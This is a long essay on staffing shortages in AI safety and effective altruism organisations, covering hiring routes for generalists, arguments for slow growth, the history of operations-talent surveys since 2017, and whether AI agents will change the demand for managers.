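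An organisation could also split a job between an experienced outsider as director of operations and a younger insider as chief of staff, and have them meet every morning. gergo suggests similar partnerships for founding new projects. This costs two salaries, but money is plentiful and people are scarce, so it may be better than leaving one post empty for a year.

### Ways in, and their results so far

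The most ambitious new route for generalists is the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation first ran in Berkeley in summer 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, housing and travel. They spent about three months on their own project or working for an experienced leader. The programme aimed to find full-time jobs within a year for most residents who wanted them, so its main result will not be clear until summer 2027.

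*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort's projects but gives no figures for jobs. Several residents did organisation-scaling work. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of the time recruiting. Eliana Du did a similar job for the head of a team at Constellation, and Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR. These residents now have a manager who can describe their work to another employer, which generalists from outside usually lack.

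The residency mainly serves people early in their careers, so it does little directly for the experienced managers whom critics say employers are ignoring. But two of its residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, tried to help them by organising Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event in September for professionals in fields such as law, finance, government and operations. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two more programmes that came out of the residency: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy.

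Another resident, Joe Hajj, interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and found that new managers typically get no training. They learn by trial and error, or from whatever advice they can find. Hajj began testing a series of workshops for them. The finding supports the critics' case, because the insiders whom employers prefer may lack the management skills that the rejected outsiders have.

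Bryan Sukidi worked on replacing some of the private referrals. His Talent Commons directory collects what programmes and employers have learned about their applicants, with the applicants' consent, so that other employers can find a strong runner-up for one job. MATS, Constellation and Kairos were helping to test it. The directory could spare good candidates from starting again with each application, but it won't include people who have never applied to anything in the field.

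Experienced people have several shorter programmes to choose from. Successif advises each person several times over a few months on what to learn and when to apply. Gruban says some of the people Successif advises spend too long studying because they feel like impostors. High Impact Professionals supports similar people, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs a four-day accelerator. In 2026, someone who ran a career bootcamp with many experienced participants was surprised to hear that employers wanted such people, and asked for introductions. That suggests at least some of the missing managers were already in career programmes, and nobody had connected them with employers.

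Contract work lets employers and workers try each other out without losing much if the arrangement fails. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organisations don't use it enough. The employer sees real work before making a commitment, while the contractor learns how the organisation thinks and gets a reference. For example, Aaron Gertler helped to run an event, which led to a referral for a full-time job. Another commenter on gergo's article regularly introduces policy organisations to lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience, who work on single projects and don't have to join the community.

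Volunteering can work the same way. One organisation that runs courses had struggled to hire from outside the field, and found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done. It now holds volunteer days partly to find staff. But unpaid work is easiest for people who have savings or few responsibilities, and useful openings can be rare. When one of the two interviewers looked for volunteer work in autumn 2025, he found 14 opportunities he might have been able to fill. Only five were requests from an organisation, and three of those involved building an organisation.

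Employers also advise applicants to write in public. An essay about a recent AI policy or a review of a book shows a hiring manager how someone thinks, which a CV can't. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that such writing makes a candidate easier to advance. This is a reasonable test for a strategy or communications job, but for an events manager it may mostly measure a skill that the job doesn't need. Ochotnicka, who has managed programmes and events, had taken four BlueDot courses and volunteered at a conference, but said that advice to write or code a lot doesn't help someone who does neither well.

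### What candidates say

Many candidates say they need context to get the opportunities that would give them context. Peter Drotos, a hardware specialist, had spent 5 to 15 hours a week on changing career for two years and still had no offer that he wanted to accept. He had found the lack of context most limiting at the beginning, when even career advice and conferences seemed to require it. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes the difficulties of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. One reader replied that many people likewise finish introductory courses and can't find the next step.

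BlueDot Impact held an online panel in May 2026 about how generalists could enter the field. Its announcement, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, acknowledged that the way in was "largely informal" and relied mostly on referrals and familiarity with the community. Outsiders do sometimes get hired. One panellist, Joping Chai, had joined the research organisation Apollo Research as people and operations manager after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service.

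The audience was less encouraged. According to *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, it included many mid-career professionals and several people whom the Generator Residency had just rejected, and they asked how a field so short of people could be so selective. The panellists explained how to stand out from other applicants, but that didn't answer the question, because only one person can get each job. The essay's author, a student organiser, also had a friend who lost interest in AI safety after a university group rejected him from its introductory course.

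A reader of the essay suggested an explanation. Running another programme or hiring round takes time from the people who understand the work, who have the least to spare. Less experienced people therefore run many of the programmes, and as the programmes grow, participants get further from the organisations they hope to join. If so, more introductory courses will produce more frustrated applicants unless some experienced staff spend less time on their own projects and more on teaching.

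Location requirements exclude other people. Ochotnicka welcomed the Generator Residency but pointed out that someone with children, a mortgage or a job can't easily move to California for 6 to 12 weeks. Such people often have the decades of experience that employers say they need. A remote or part-time version would reach more of them, but it would provide fewer of the chance conversations that lead to so much hiring.

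Applying can also take a lot of work. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes the job search of someone moving into AI safety, who sent 24 applications and then another 27 in the first four months of 2025. Those four months included seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510, and eight interviews with five organisations. The applicant kept going despite 50 rejections, and treated each application, test and interview as a way to find out which jobs were suitable. The rejections could mean that employers overlooked a capable person, or that the jobs were a poor match.

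Other people give up or go elsewhere. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had ever made. One senior professional said that working on AI governance at a large company would be easier and probably better paid, although she thought she would do less good there. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* argues that the best managers may never apply, because they are used to recruiters approaching them, have little time for reading lists, and expect to learn a new industry after they start. It advises organisations to check that these managers care about the mission, hire them, and then give them time to learn during working hours.

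An organisation could test that advice on its next few vacancies by hiring both experienced outsiders and insiders for similar jobs, teaching the outsiders intensively for three months, and asking colleagues a year later how good each person's decisions had been. Employers who insist on context rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, and their critics don't know either.

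## The case for growing slowly or staying small

Even an organisation that can find good managers may do better to hire slowly. People who hold this view think career advice understates the downsides of growth, because the benefits of a new hire are easy to see while the downsides affect colleagues a little at a time. Few of them oppose growth altogether, but they want organisations to look first for other ways to get more done, and to take longer over each expansion.

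### How growth changes an organisation

In the LessWrong post *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, Raemon describes what happens as a company adds layers of management. In a two-person company that makes widgets, the chief executive can see whether the widgets sell, and the other person can see whether they work. A middle manager sees neither directly but talks to both people. With three layers of middle managers, those in the central layer never talk to anyone who makes widgets or answers for the company's results. They have to judge each other by reports, so they promote people whose reports look good, and those people later promote others like themselves.

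Raemon thinks this is especially dangerous in AI safety, because the field has nothing like sales figures. It may take years to learn whether a research project made AI safer, so a team can look productive for a long time without helping. At one effective altruist organisation, an employee who managed the office asked colleagues not to mention problems in public channels, where a senior manager would see them. The organisation took several months to find out and dismiss this person. At Spotify, Raemon was building a tool to give new staff the right software and permissions when it turned out that another office was building an overlapping one. Each side found reasons to keep its own project. Both carried on for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished.

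Raemon calls these arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy", and accepts that large organisations suit fairly simple tasks. The worst version of the problem is also less of a concern for small organisations, because they need few layers of management. If every manager looks after seven people, one layer of middle managers is enough for 57 staff and two layers are enough for 400. Few independent AI safety organisations are close to needing a third. But employees can start hiding problems in much smaller organisations, since this takes only one employee and one manager who doesn't see the work.

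Other problems with growth begin when an organisation is tiny. In *Don't grow your org fast*, a long-serving employee of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, argues that four people who spend most of their time together can debate a plan until they all understand it the same way. With five to eight people, a whole-team meeting still works, but less well. By ten or twelve, not everyone can take part, and some staff start to learn about decisions from their managers.

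A small team can also change direction more easily. A few years after relaunching LessWrong, its head, Oliver Habryka, decided that the community needed a physical meeting place more than a better website. All but one of his five or six colleagues switched to the new project, which became the conference venue Lighthaven. The Lightcone employee doubts that 20 or 40 software engineers would have agreed to spend their days designing rooms and managing builders. Habryka would have had to replace most of them, so he would probably have kept working on the website.

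Fast hiring is also risky because people who have barely learned how the organisation works soon start choosing and training the next recruits. Lightcone once traced a fault on its website to a decision made by someone on a work trial and approved by a fairly new colleague who didn't know one of the team's basic principles.

Leaders may sometimes hire for the status and pay that come with a larger staff. A staff of 1,000 sounds more impressive than one of 100, and someone who leads ten people can usually expect a better title and more pay than someone who leads two. A leader might hire a designer when they could have taught a current employee to design, or add staff to a task that nobody needed to do. The Lightcone employee admits that this explanation is speculative.

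Lightcone's solution is for Habryka to manage almost everyone in the core team. This keeps him in touch with the work, but it leaves him less time for anything else, and decisions may have to wait for him. A chief of staff could ease this problem. One experienced manager replied to Raemon that chief executives can do harm by staying too close to the details, particularly if they once did the work themselves and their views of it are out of date.

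### Penrose's limit on the speed of growth

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose asked how fast a company could grow, when most economists studying company growth in the 1950s were asking how large one could become before it grew inefficient. Her answer drew on what she had seen inside the Hercules Powder Company, an American explosives and chemicals manufacturer. Michie and Oughton (2024), in *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*, explain that she saw the abilities of a company's managers as the main limit on its growth.

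*50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (Mahoney, 2009) sets out the argument that a company can become very large as long as it doesn't grow too quickly. Managers work well together because they know the company and each other's habits. A newcomer, however capable, doesn't have this knowledge, and the company can't buy it. As Penrose wrote, "Experience itself can never be transmitted" (quoted in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, Kor and Mahoney, 2004). Only the existing managers can bring newcomers into the team, which leaves them less time to run the company. The number of managers a company already has therefore limits how many it can absorb in the next year, and if it hires more than that, the quality of its work falls. Once the newcomers have settled in, everyone has time for the next expansion.

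In a simple model, each manager has *s* spare hours a week, and each new manager needs *t* hours a week of an experienced colleague's time for a year. The number of managers can then grow by at most a fraction *s*/*t* a year. If *s* is 4 and *t* is 10, the limit is 40 per cent, so ten managers can take on four more in a year.

Suppose the ten managers hire ten more instead. The newcomers need 100 hours of teaching a week, but their colleagues have only 40 to spare. The organisation can give each newcomer four hours instead of ten, or each experienced manager can take another six hours a week from the people they already manage. For a manager with seven staff, that is about 50 minutes per person, roughly the length of a weekly meeting. If it grew by 40 per cent a year, the organisation would still have almost 20 managers after two years.

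An organisation can also raise the limit. Operations staff can increase *s* by taking over expenses and scheduling, and a good handbook can reduce *t*. Penrose's theory therefore supports part of the case for organisation-scaling work, since it treats managers as the bottleneck. But it also implies that an organisation can't fix a shortage of managers quickly by hiring many at once. Even a manager from another AI safety group, who already knows the field, must learn how their new colleagues work.

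The evidence from companies mostly fits the theory. *Penrose's The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, a review from 2016, describes a study of 4,000 Massachusetts factories in which those that grew fast in one period tended to grow more slowly in the next. That could also happen because factories rarely have exceptionally good years in a row. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* reports the same pattern for Japanese companies in the United States, in industries that were highly globalised and unionised and relied heavily on knowledge that is hard to write down. AI safety research also relies on such knowledge, though it has no strong unions.

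Law firms are a closer comparison, because partners supervise junior lawyers much as senior researchers supervise junior ones. A study of large American firms between 1995 and 1999, described in the review, found that expanding into new specialisms or cities was profitable on average. But firms that expanded a lot while also giving each partner many juniors to supervise made significantly less profit per partner.

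Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its headcount in a year, and one of its members thought its grants were still about as good. In the model above, each original member would have had to spend 20 hours a week teaching two newcomers. This seems to be only weak evidence against Penrose's limit, because the team still had only six people in late 2025, and experienced staff elsewhere in the much larger organisation could run the hiring and help with difficult grants. Any loss of quality might also take years to show. Penrose's limit does seem to affect the organisation as a whole, since a shortage of experienced managers restricts how many recent graduates it can hire.

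### Do small teams produce more original research?

Advocates of small groups can also cite *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). The paper analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products to see whether each one had opened a new direction or developed an existing one.

Their measure depends on what later work cites. For a given paper, let *A* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works in its reference list. Let *B* be the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only works in the reference list. The paper's disruption score is then

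*D* = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *R*).

For example, if six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that later researchers cite the paper and ignore what came before it, while −1 means that they always cite it together with earlier work.

A 2017 version of *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that larger teams had lower scores for disruption. Papers by single authors were as likely as those by teams of five to be among the most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to be among the most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas. About two thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and allowed for differences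 in topic.

Two of their other results matter for AI safety. The pattern didn't hold in computing and engineering, possibly because the data covered only journals and researchers in those fields publish much of their work at conferences. Small teams with government funding were also no more disruptive than large ones. In *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans told UChicago News that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate projects. But if applying for grants makes small teams more cautious, funding more of them may not be enough to produce more disruptive work.

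*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) challenged the main result. It examined 7.8 million articles and found that team size had a tiny effect, which became positive for teams of eight or more. The original study had used percentile rankings, which made small differences look large because most papers score close to zero. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) replied that the 2024 paper had counted citations for only five years after publication. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention, and the advantage of small teams returned when Lin and colleagues counted citations for ten years or more.

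The latest analysis favours larger teams, even over long periods. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more works. Later papers are more likely to cite something from a longer reference list, which lowers the original paper's disruption score even if it is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty.

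Huang and Xie also devised a new score, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it identifies prize-winning papers much better than the old score. Testing the scores on prize-winning papers may favour the new one, though. A paper with far more citations than the works it cites will usually score well, and both prize-winning papers and papers by large teams tend to have many citations. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes research more original.

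These disputes make the study weak evidence for keeping an AI safety organisation small. It also measured the number of authors on a paper, which can be very different from the size of an organisation. An organisation of 100 people can publish papers with three authors each, and ten groups of ten people can write a paper together.

### Effective Ventures and the Future of Humanity Institute

Small projects can avoid some of the disadvantages of being small by sharing a back office. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, was the legal home of projects including 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can. Each project had its own leaders and plans, while a central team provided services such as finance, legal help and payroll. A small team could therefore start hiring without first registering a charity.

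The projects also shared their legal risks. Effective Ventures had received money from FTX, and after the exchange collapsed in November 2022, FTX's bankruptcy estate had claims against the charities. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it had settled these claims for about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022, and that its projects would become separate organisations. In *Downsides of small organizations in EA*, Gooen (2023) says he had heard that the collapse caused problems for all the projects, including those with no other connection to FTX. A commenter on *More centralisation* who mostly favours larger organisations thought their biggest drawback was that one serious mistake at the top can bring down many projects.

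Gooen doesn't conclude that Effective Ventures was too large, and points out that the American Civil Liberties Union has more than 1,000 employees and the Gates Foundation about 1,600. The problem came from combining many separate projects in one legal body, and could have arisen with half as many staff. Separating the projects also created a lot of operations work, since each needed its own board, bank accounts and payroll. This may help explain why 80,000 Hours had such a large operations team in 2025.

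The Future of Humanity Institute was small, and Tanya Singh once did most of the operations work there for about 20 people. But it belonged to Oxford University, which controlled its contracts and finances. Starting in 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring, according to the institute's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

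A small organisation can therefore suffer from bureaucracy if it depends on a large one. Better hiring rounds or faster expense claims wouldn't have helped an institute that wasn't allowed to hire. But running the institute also meant maintaining good relations with the university. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, wrote in its final report that the institute had not invested enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. This is the institute's own account, and nobody knows whether more effort would have saved the institute.

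### What small organisations lack

Gooen runs a research organisation that had two people when he wrote his essay. He had spent months on tasks such as choosing accountants and setting up payments, which a larger organisation would have done once for everybody. He later arranged for Rethink Priorities to provide some of these services. That helped, but the charity could take on only a limited number of other groups.

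Small organisations also depend heavily on particular people. Funders often give money because they trust a founder, so the founder can't easily move to another project where they would be more useful. Employees who want to try different work or get away from a difficult colleague may be able to change teams in a large organisation, but in a small one they usually have to resign and apply elsewhere, which Gooen estimates can take from two to more than six months. He also missed having experienced colleagues to learn from, and would hesitate to recommend such a small group to someone early in their career.

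Supervision is another weakness of small organisations. A manager in a large organisation usually has a full-time boss, but the head of a small charity answers to a board whose members are often unpaid and meet in their spare time. Gooen thinks small organisations have only replaced middle managers with boards and funders, who find it just as hard to judge work they don't see.

He also argues that a single-purpose charity can find it harder than a large organisation to end an unnecessary project. A large organisation can give the project's staff other work. A single-purpose charity would have to close and dismiss everyone, so its leaders have a strong reason to convince themselves that the work is still useful. Funders who lose interest tend to suggest applying to someone else, and the charity may spend months doing so before it lays anyone off. Raemon and Gooen could both be right, because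 people in organisations of any size dislike ending their own projects.

One reader replied that founders work much harder for an organisation that feels like their own. Gooen partly agreed, but said he could be happy inside a larger organisation that gave him enough freedom. He wants more organisations made up of independent teams that share lawyers and recruiters and can become separate later. He also suggests more mergers and temporary staff exchanges. These changes would regroup the field's existing staff without requiring many more hires.

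Organisations that decide to grow need to budget for managers. The manager of a fund that helps global health charities expand advises donors to be very sceptical of plans to reach a huge scale without new senior staff. Such plans usually assume that the founders can manage many more people while still raising money and setting strategy. The fund manager suggests asking what the organisation chart will look like in three years and what the founders will be doing by then. More than eight people reporting to one manager is a warning sign, and five or fewer would be better.

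Donors who judge charities by their current costs can discourage this kind of hiring. A managing director on $200,000 takes up 20 per cent of a $1 million budget but only 2 per cent of a $10 million one. If the charity waits until the salary looks affordable, the director will arrive after the growth they were supposed to manage. The fund manager doesn't see this problem in the existential-risk organisations he reviews, which tend to have strong back offices because their funders gave them large grants early on. For these organisations, Penrose's limit suggests that donors should instead ask how many hours a week the current managers have free to train new ones.

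## Whether the shortage lasts: the record since 2017 and the effect of AI

Managers take years to become good at the job, so someone who starts training now needs the shortage to last that long. Effective altruism has had a similar shortage before. 80,000 Hours called operations a bottleneck in 2018, reported in 2020 that posts had become easier to fill, and acknowledged in early 2022 that the shortage might have returned.

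### The first operations shortage

*What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) describes an August 2017 survey in which 80,000 Hours asked 38 people, most of them staff of effective altruist organisations, which skills they needed more of. Ten wanted more operations staff for their own organisation, and 13 thought the movement as a whole needed them. More people wanted generalist researchers (20) and managers (15) for their own organisation.

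Seven months later Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda of 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*. The *Operations* page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, still uses their definition of the term. Their main evidence was the 2017 survey, in which they now ranked operations third. According to a footnote in *Operations management*, the current version of the article, this ranking counted only types of job and left out qualities such as good judgement and broad skill sets such as policy expertise. They also argued that funding had suddenly increased, and that a movement full of researchers, philosophers and software engineers had few people good at operations.

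When 80,000 Hours repeated the survey in June 2018, operations ranked first. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that 20 people wanted more operations staff for their own organisation, twice as many as ten months earlier, and 21 wanted more for the movement. Many organisations were growing, so some of this increase was probably real. But the 37 respondents included three people from 80,000 Hours and several from organisations whose staff it had interviewed for the article. People who have just read that operations is a bottleneck may be more likely to pick it from a list.

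Applicants soon found that these jobs could be hard to get even when employers complained of a shortage. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, from early 2019, describes how someone with a background in medicine and research applied for 20 posts in a year without receiving an offer. Six of the posts were in operations or similar work, and the applicant reached the last stage for four of those, including chief of staff to the philosopher William MacAskill and head of research operations at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Those six applications took about 95 hours, and all 20 took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, though that is weak evidence of ability in operations work.

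Another person who looked for operations and research jobs in 2018 did much better. They had started two local effective altruism groups and worked part-time for a small family foundation for a year. Open Philanthropy referred them to a Centre for Effective Altruism event for people interested in operations. They then applied to eight organisations and spent about 70 hours on tests and interviews. A research centre in Berkeley, which seemed to have very few candidates, offered them a job. They accepted another at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had about as many open posts as people on trial. These are only two cases, but they suggest that contacts and some relevant experience made a big difference.

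By July 2019 leaders seemed less worried about operations. The Centre for Effective Altruism asked a similar group the 2018 question, and 33 people replied. Mentions of operations fell further than those of any other skill, by 16 or about 40 per cent, although it still ranked sixth. More people wanted operations staff for their own organisation than for the movement, so some may have wrongly assumed that other employers had solved the problem. When asked what else limited their organisations, respondents most often said they lacked the capacity to manage and train new people.

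In 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note to its article saying that the need for operations managers had become somewhat smaller. More people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and hiring from outside the movement seemed easier than before. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, which left fewer open posts and more competition for each. 80,000 Hours still expected the movement to need more operations managers as it grew.

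A sceptical blogger went further that year, collecting the results of several hiring rounds in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* and concluding that most organisations could find the people they wanted. For example, the Effective Altruism Foundation received 66 applications within two weeks for one research post and one operations post, and filled both. But the blogger found no evidence about directors of operations and left them out. The analysis shows that some junior posts were easy to fill, which does not rule out a shortage of senior people.

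The 2018 and 2019 surveys both asked what organisations would need over the next five years. Demand for operations staff fell by 40 per cent between the two surveys, which should not have happened if leaders had been good at predicting their needs. They were probably thinking mostly about the posts they were then trying to fill. Similarly, according to 80,000 Hours, organisations had a significant need for web developers in 2016, but in the 2017 survey nobody thought the movement as a whole needed more of them.

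A shortage of junior staff can end quickly because thousands of people read the same career advice and some of them apply at the same time. Advice can't end a shortage of senior staff as quickly, because someone can learn to run a conference within a year but can't gain ten years' management experience in that time.

### The dispute of 2022

In January 2022 an anonymous policy worker asked whether 80,000 Hours' note was out of date. Senior people at three or more organisations had told the worker that a lack of operations skills was holding back valuable projects, including some nobody had been able to start.

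Abraham Rowe of the research charity Rethink Priorities had hired operations staff for two organisations and never noticed a shortage. One operations job around 2018 attracted at least 50 applications worth considering, and by 2022 such jobs regularly attracted more than 100. Rowe saw about ten highly skilled candidates in each round by then, up from two or three in 2018. Rowe and several colleagues in similar jobs had found hiring easy, so they were surprised when 80,000 Hours first made operations a priority.

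By contrast, people had asked a recruiter at Open Philanthropy for recommendations for operations posts more often than for any other kind of job over the previous year. The recruiter could easily think of more than ten organisations or projects that were struggling to find skilled operations staff who shared their aims. Older organisations were expanding, many new ones were starting, and Open Philanthropy itself was hiring for almost every operations function.

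Part of the disagreement was about which jobs count as operations. Someone who had worked in operations at an AI research centre for two years rated the need for each kind of post from zero to ten. Zero meant there were too many people, and ten meant employers would pay a $20,000 bonus just to hire someone. Junior project managers scored five, experienced project managers and chief operating officers seven, other managers eight, and personal assistants and chiefs of staff nine. The policy worker agreed that the severe shortage was of people who could lead an organisation. Rowe thought "operations" was an odd name for that. Rethink Priorities' hiring since 2020 fits this explanation. Its most competitive round was for an operations associate, and far fewer people applied for its management posts.

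Location also mattered. Rowe's employers were entirely remote, while most of the organisations that others described as struggling wanted people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Operations salaries are less attractive there because living costs are high and nearby technical jobs pay much more. One commenter said that animal welfare charities can recruit from a large existing movement. Another suspected that well-known organisations receive many applications and new ones receive few.

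Even employers hiring for the same role could disagree about whether there is a shortage. Suppose 15 organisations each want one head of operations, and the same ten strong candidates apply to all of them. Every employer sees ten strong candidates, about as many as Rowe did, but at least five employers will hire none of them. Those who offer remote work or better pay will probably hire first and see no shortage, while those who hire last will think good candidates have disappeared.

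Rowe later wrote in a note on the answer that it probably understated unmet demand, because so many others were struggling to hire, and that it shouldn't be the top answer. Rowe's own experience of hiring had not changed, and it remains good evidence that some employers found operations staff easily.

An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the shortage had probably eased by early 2020 and might have worsened since. They explained that 80,000 Hours had removed operations from its list of priority careers partly because the list already included working at effective altruist organisations in general. The removal was therefore weaker evidence of falling demand than it might have seemed. In the current version of the article, 80,000 Hours has dropped the 2020 note and writes that the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 has increased the need for operations staff.

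### After the money disappeared

That growth ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some projects lost grants they would have used to hire operations staff, and people who lost their jobs became available to other employers. But the collapse also created operations work for the projects that had to leave Effective Ventures. Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect on demand. 80,000 Hours kept recommending this kind of work, and its *Topic archive* shows that it first published its guide to organisation building in September 2023.

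That year Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 replied. The experts most wanted more people from information security, followed by academics and promising doctoral students in machine learning. The question was about which groups deserved more outreach, and a profession is easier to reach than future chiefs of staff. Asked separately what technical AI safety needed, respondents mentioned both senior researchers and "executors". One respondent complained of too much funding when asked what was going badly in AI safety, so the loss of FTX's money evidently hadn't left everyone in the field short.

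Money was a greater concern among leaders of the wider movement. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, the organisations at a meeting of movement leaders estimated that they could make good use of another $86 million over the next year. The organisers had chosen many of the 25 respondents for their work on funding and branding, which may have influenced this answer. Respondents rated leadership and strategy an average of 6.8 on a scale of one to seven, and also rated management highly. Operations did not stand out, but respondents agreed more about its value than about the value of most other skills.

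| Survey | Respondents | Operations | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | 23 mentions | 33 mentions |
| 2018 | 37 | 41 mentions | 37 mentions |
| 2019 | 33 | About 25 mentions | Still in high demand |
| 2024 | 25 | Not among the skills that stood out | Among the highest rated |

The mentions combine what respondents wanted for their own organisation and for the movement. The surveys are too small and too different to compare exactly, but demand for managers was high in all of them, whether or not money was plentiful. Demand for operations staff rose and fell. Leaders' answers in 2025 and 2026, described earlier, were again about senior people such as chiefs of staff. Someone who wants their skills to stay in demand would therefore do better to aim for a management role than to stay in junior operations posts.

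These surveys also help explain why so many capable people get rejected. A field can have too many applicants for most of its jobs even when it has too few for the jobs on which the others depend. One person who hires researchers said there were tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to employ, but very few who could develop a strategy and carry it out independently.

### Better measures than opinion

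Employers can only be short of staff at a particular salary. A reader whose comments appear with *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* compared this to onions, which may be scarce at ten rupees a kilo, but if the price rises, traders bring more from other countries. A failed search for a head of operations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the salary offered.

Some employers can't raise pay. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told 80,000 Hours that universities use fixed salary scales, so project managers with the same skills earn more in business. A shortage with this cause could last for decades, no matter how many people train for the work. But if an independent charity has money and still won't pay more, it may not need these staff as badly as its leaders claim.

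Pay is therefore a useful measure. If good managers are becoming scarcer, their salaries should rise faster than those of researchers at the same organisations. Comparing jobs at the same employer helps because salaries could also rise if organisations have become richer. Job adverts already contain most of the necessary information, so someone could compare advertised salaries from year to year, but nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

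The time an employer takes to fill a post is another measure, but it is misleading if it counts only filled posts. Suppose ten organisations look for a chief operating officer. Six find one after three months, and the other four are still looking after a year. The average for the filled posts is three months, which makes hiring look easy because it leaves out the four organisations that had the most trouble. It would be better to report the share of posts still open after a year, which is 40 per cent in this example, and to report that share for research posts too.

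Organisations should also count the searches they abandon. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, filled only 17 of about 20 places in 2019, and would have accepted more people if it had found better candidates. The next year, its applications rose from about 140 to about 2,000 for a similar number of places. Coefficient Giving's unfilled grantmaking posts are a more recent example. The evidence on abandoned searches for chiefs of staff and heads of operations is only anecdotal.

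An employer whose offers are often refused may need to improve the pay, the location or the job itself. If it rarely finds anyone worth an offer, either suitable people are scarce or its standards are too high. Hiring data from the Centre for Effective Altruism cover 12 vacancies between January 2021 and April 2022, when it was growing quickly. The centre made offers to 1.9 per cent of applicants and hired about 2 per cent, so nearly everyone it chose seems to have accepted. At Ashby, a recruitment software company, 8 per cent of applicants received offers and 4 per cent took the job.

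The centre's analysis left out its operations posts, so it doesn't show how hard it was to find someone to run the finances. It shows only that one well-known employer could choose from many applicants for other jobs and that its offers were attractive.

Zurek ends *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* with a list of information that the field should publish, including forecasts of hiring needs and the number of people in each kind of job. Data on how long posts stay open would be at least as useful. A funder that supports 50 organisations could ask each of them for the opening date, closing date, salary and result of every search, and publish the totals without naming anyone. After two years, people choosing a career would learn much more from these figures than from another survey of leaders.

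### Will AI agents replace managers or need more of them?

80,000 Hours expects AI to increase the need for managers, though AI could end even a long-lasting shortage if it does the work. As organisations delegate more tasks to AI, 80,000 Hours argues, they will need more experienced people to check the results, teach colleagues to use the tools and coordinate teams of humans and AI systems. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on MATS's interviews with employers, makes a similar prediction for research. It reports that progress in AI is already increasing the demand for senior researchers and that the need for junior ones will probably fall.

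Both predictions rely on AI automating research faster than management. One reason to expect this is that a computer can check the results of many research tasks. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, can write an experiment, run it, detect that it failed and try again within minutes, whereas a manager may wait a year to learn whether a promotion was wise. Managers also rely on private conversations that nobody writes down, and staff may not accept a machine's decision about their pay or dismissal. In any case, a charity's human directors remain legally responsible for the charity.

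AI agents could increase the demand for managers by letting each researcher run more projects. Suppose 12 researchers each run one project, and a research manager can keep track of six projects. The group needs two managers. If agents let each researcher run three projects, the group has 36 projects and needs six managers. But agents may help the managers too, for example by summarising results and flagging delays. If each manager can then follow 12 projects, the group needs three managers, and if each can follow 18, it still needs two.

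In general, if agents multiply the projects per researcher by *r* and the projects per manager by *m*, the group needs *r*/*m* times as many managers. 80,000 Hours' prediction is right if *r* is larger than *m*, but nobody has good estimates of either. The group might also lack the money or ideas for 36 projects. It could then run the original 12 projects with four researchers and would need no more managers than before.

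There is also a good argument that agents will take over operations first. Much of this work is short computer tasks, such as matching receipts to payments, arranging travel or drafting a contract from a template. Millions of businesses need these tasks done, so software companies have a strong reason to automate them, and a small AI safety group can buy the same software. By contrast, few companies would build a tool just for choosing participants for an AI safety fellowship.

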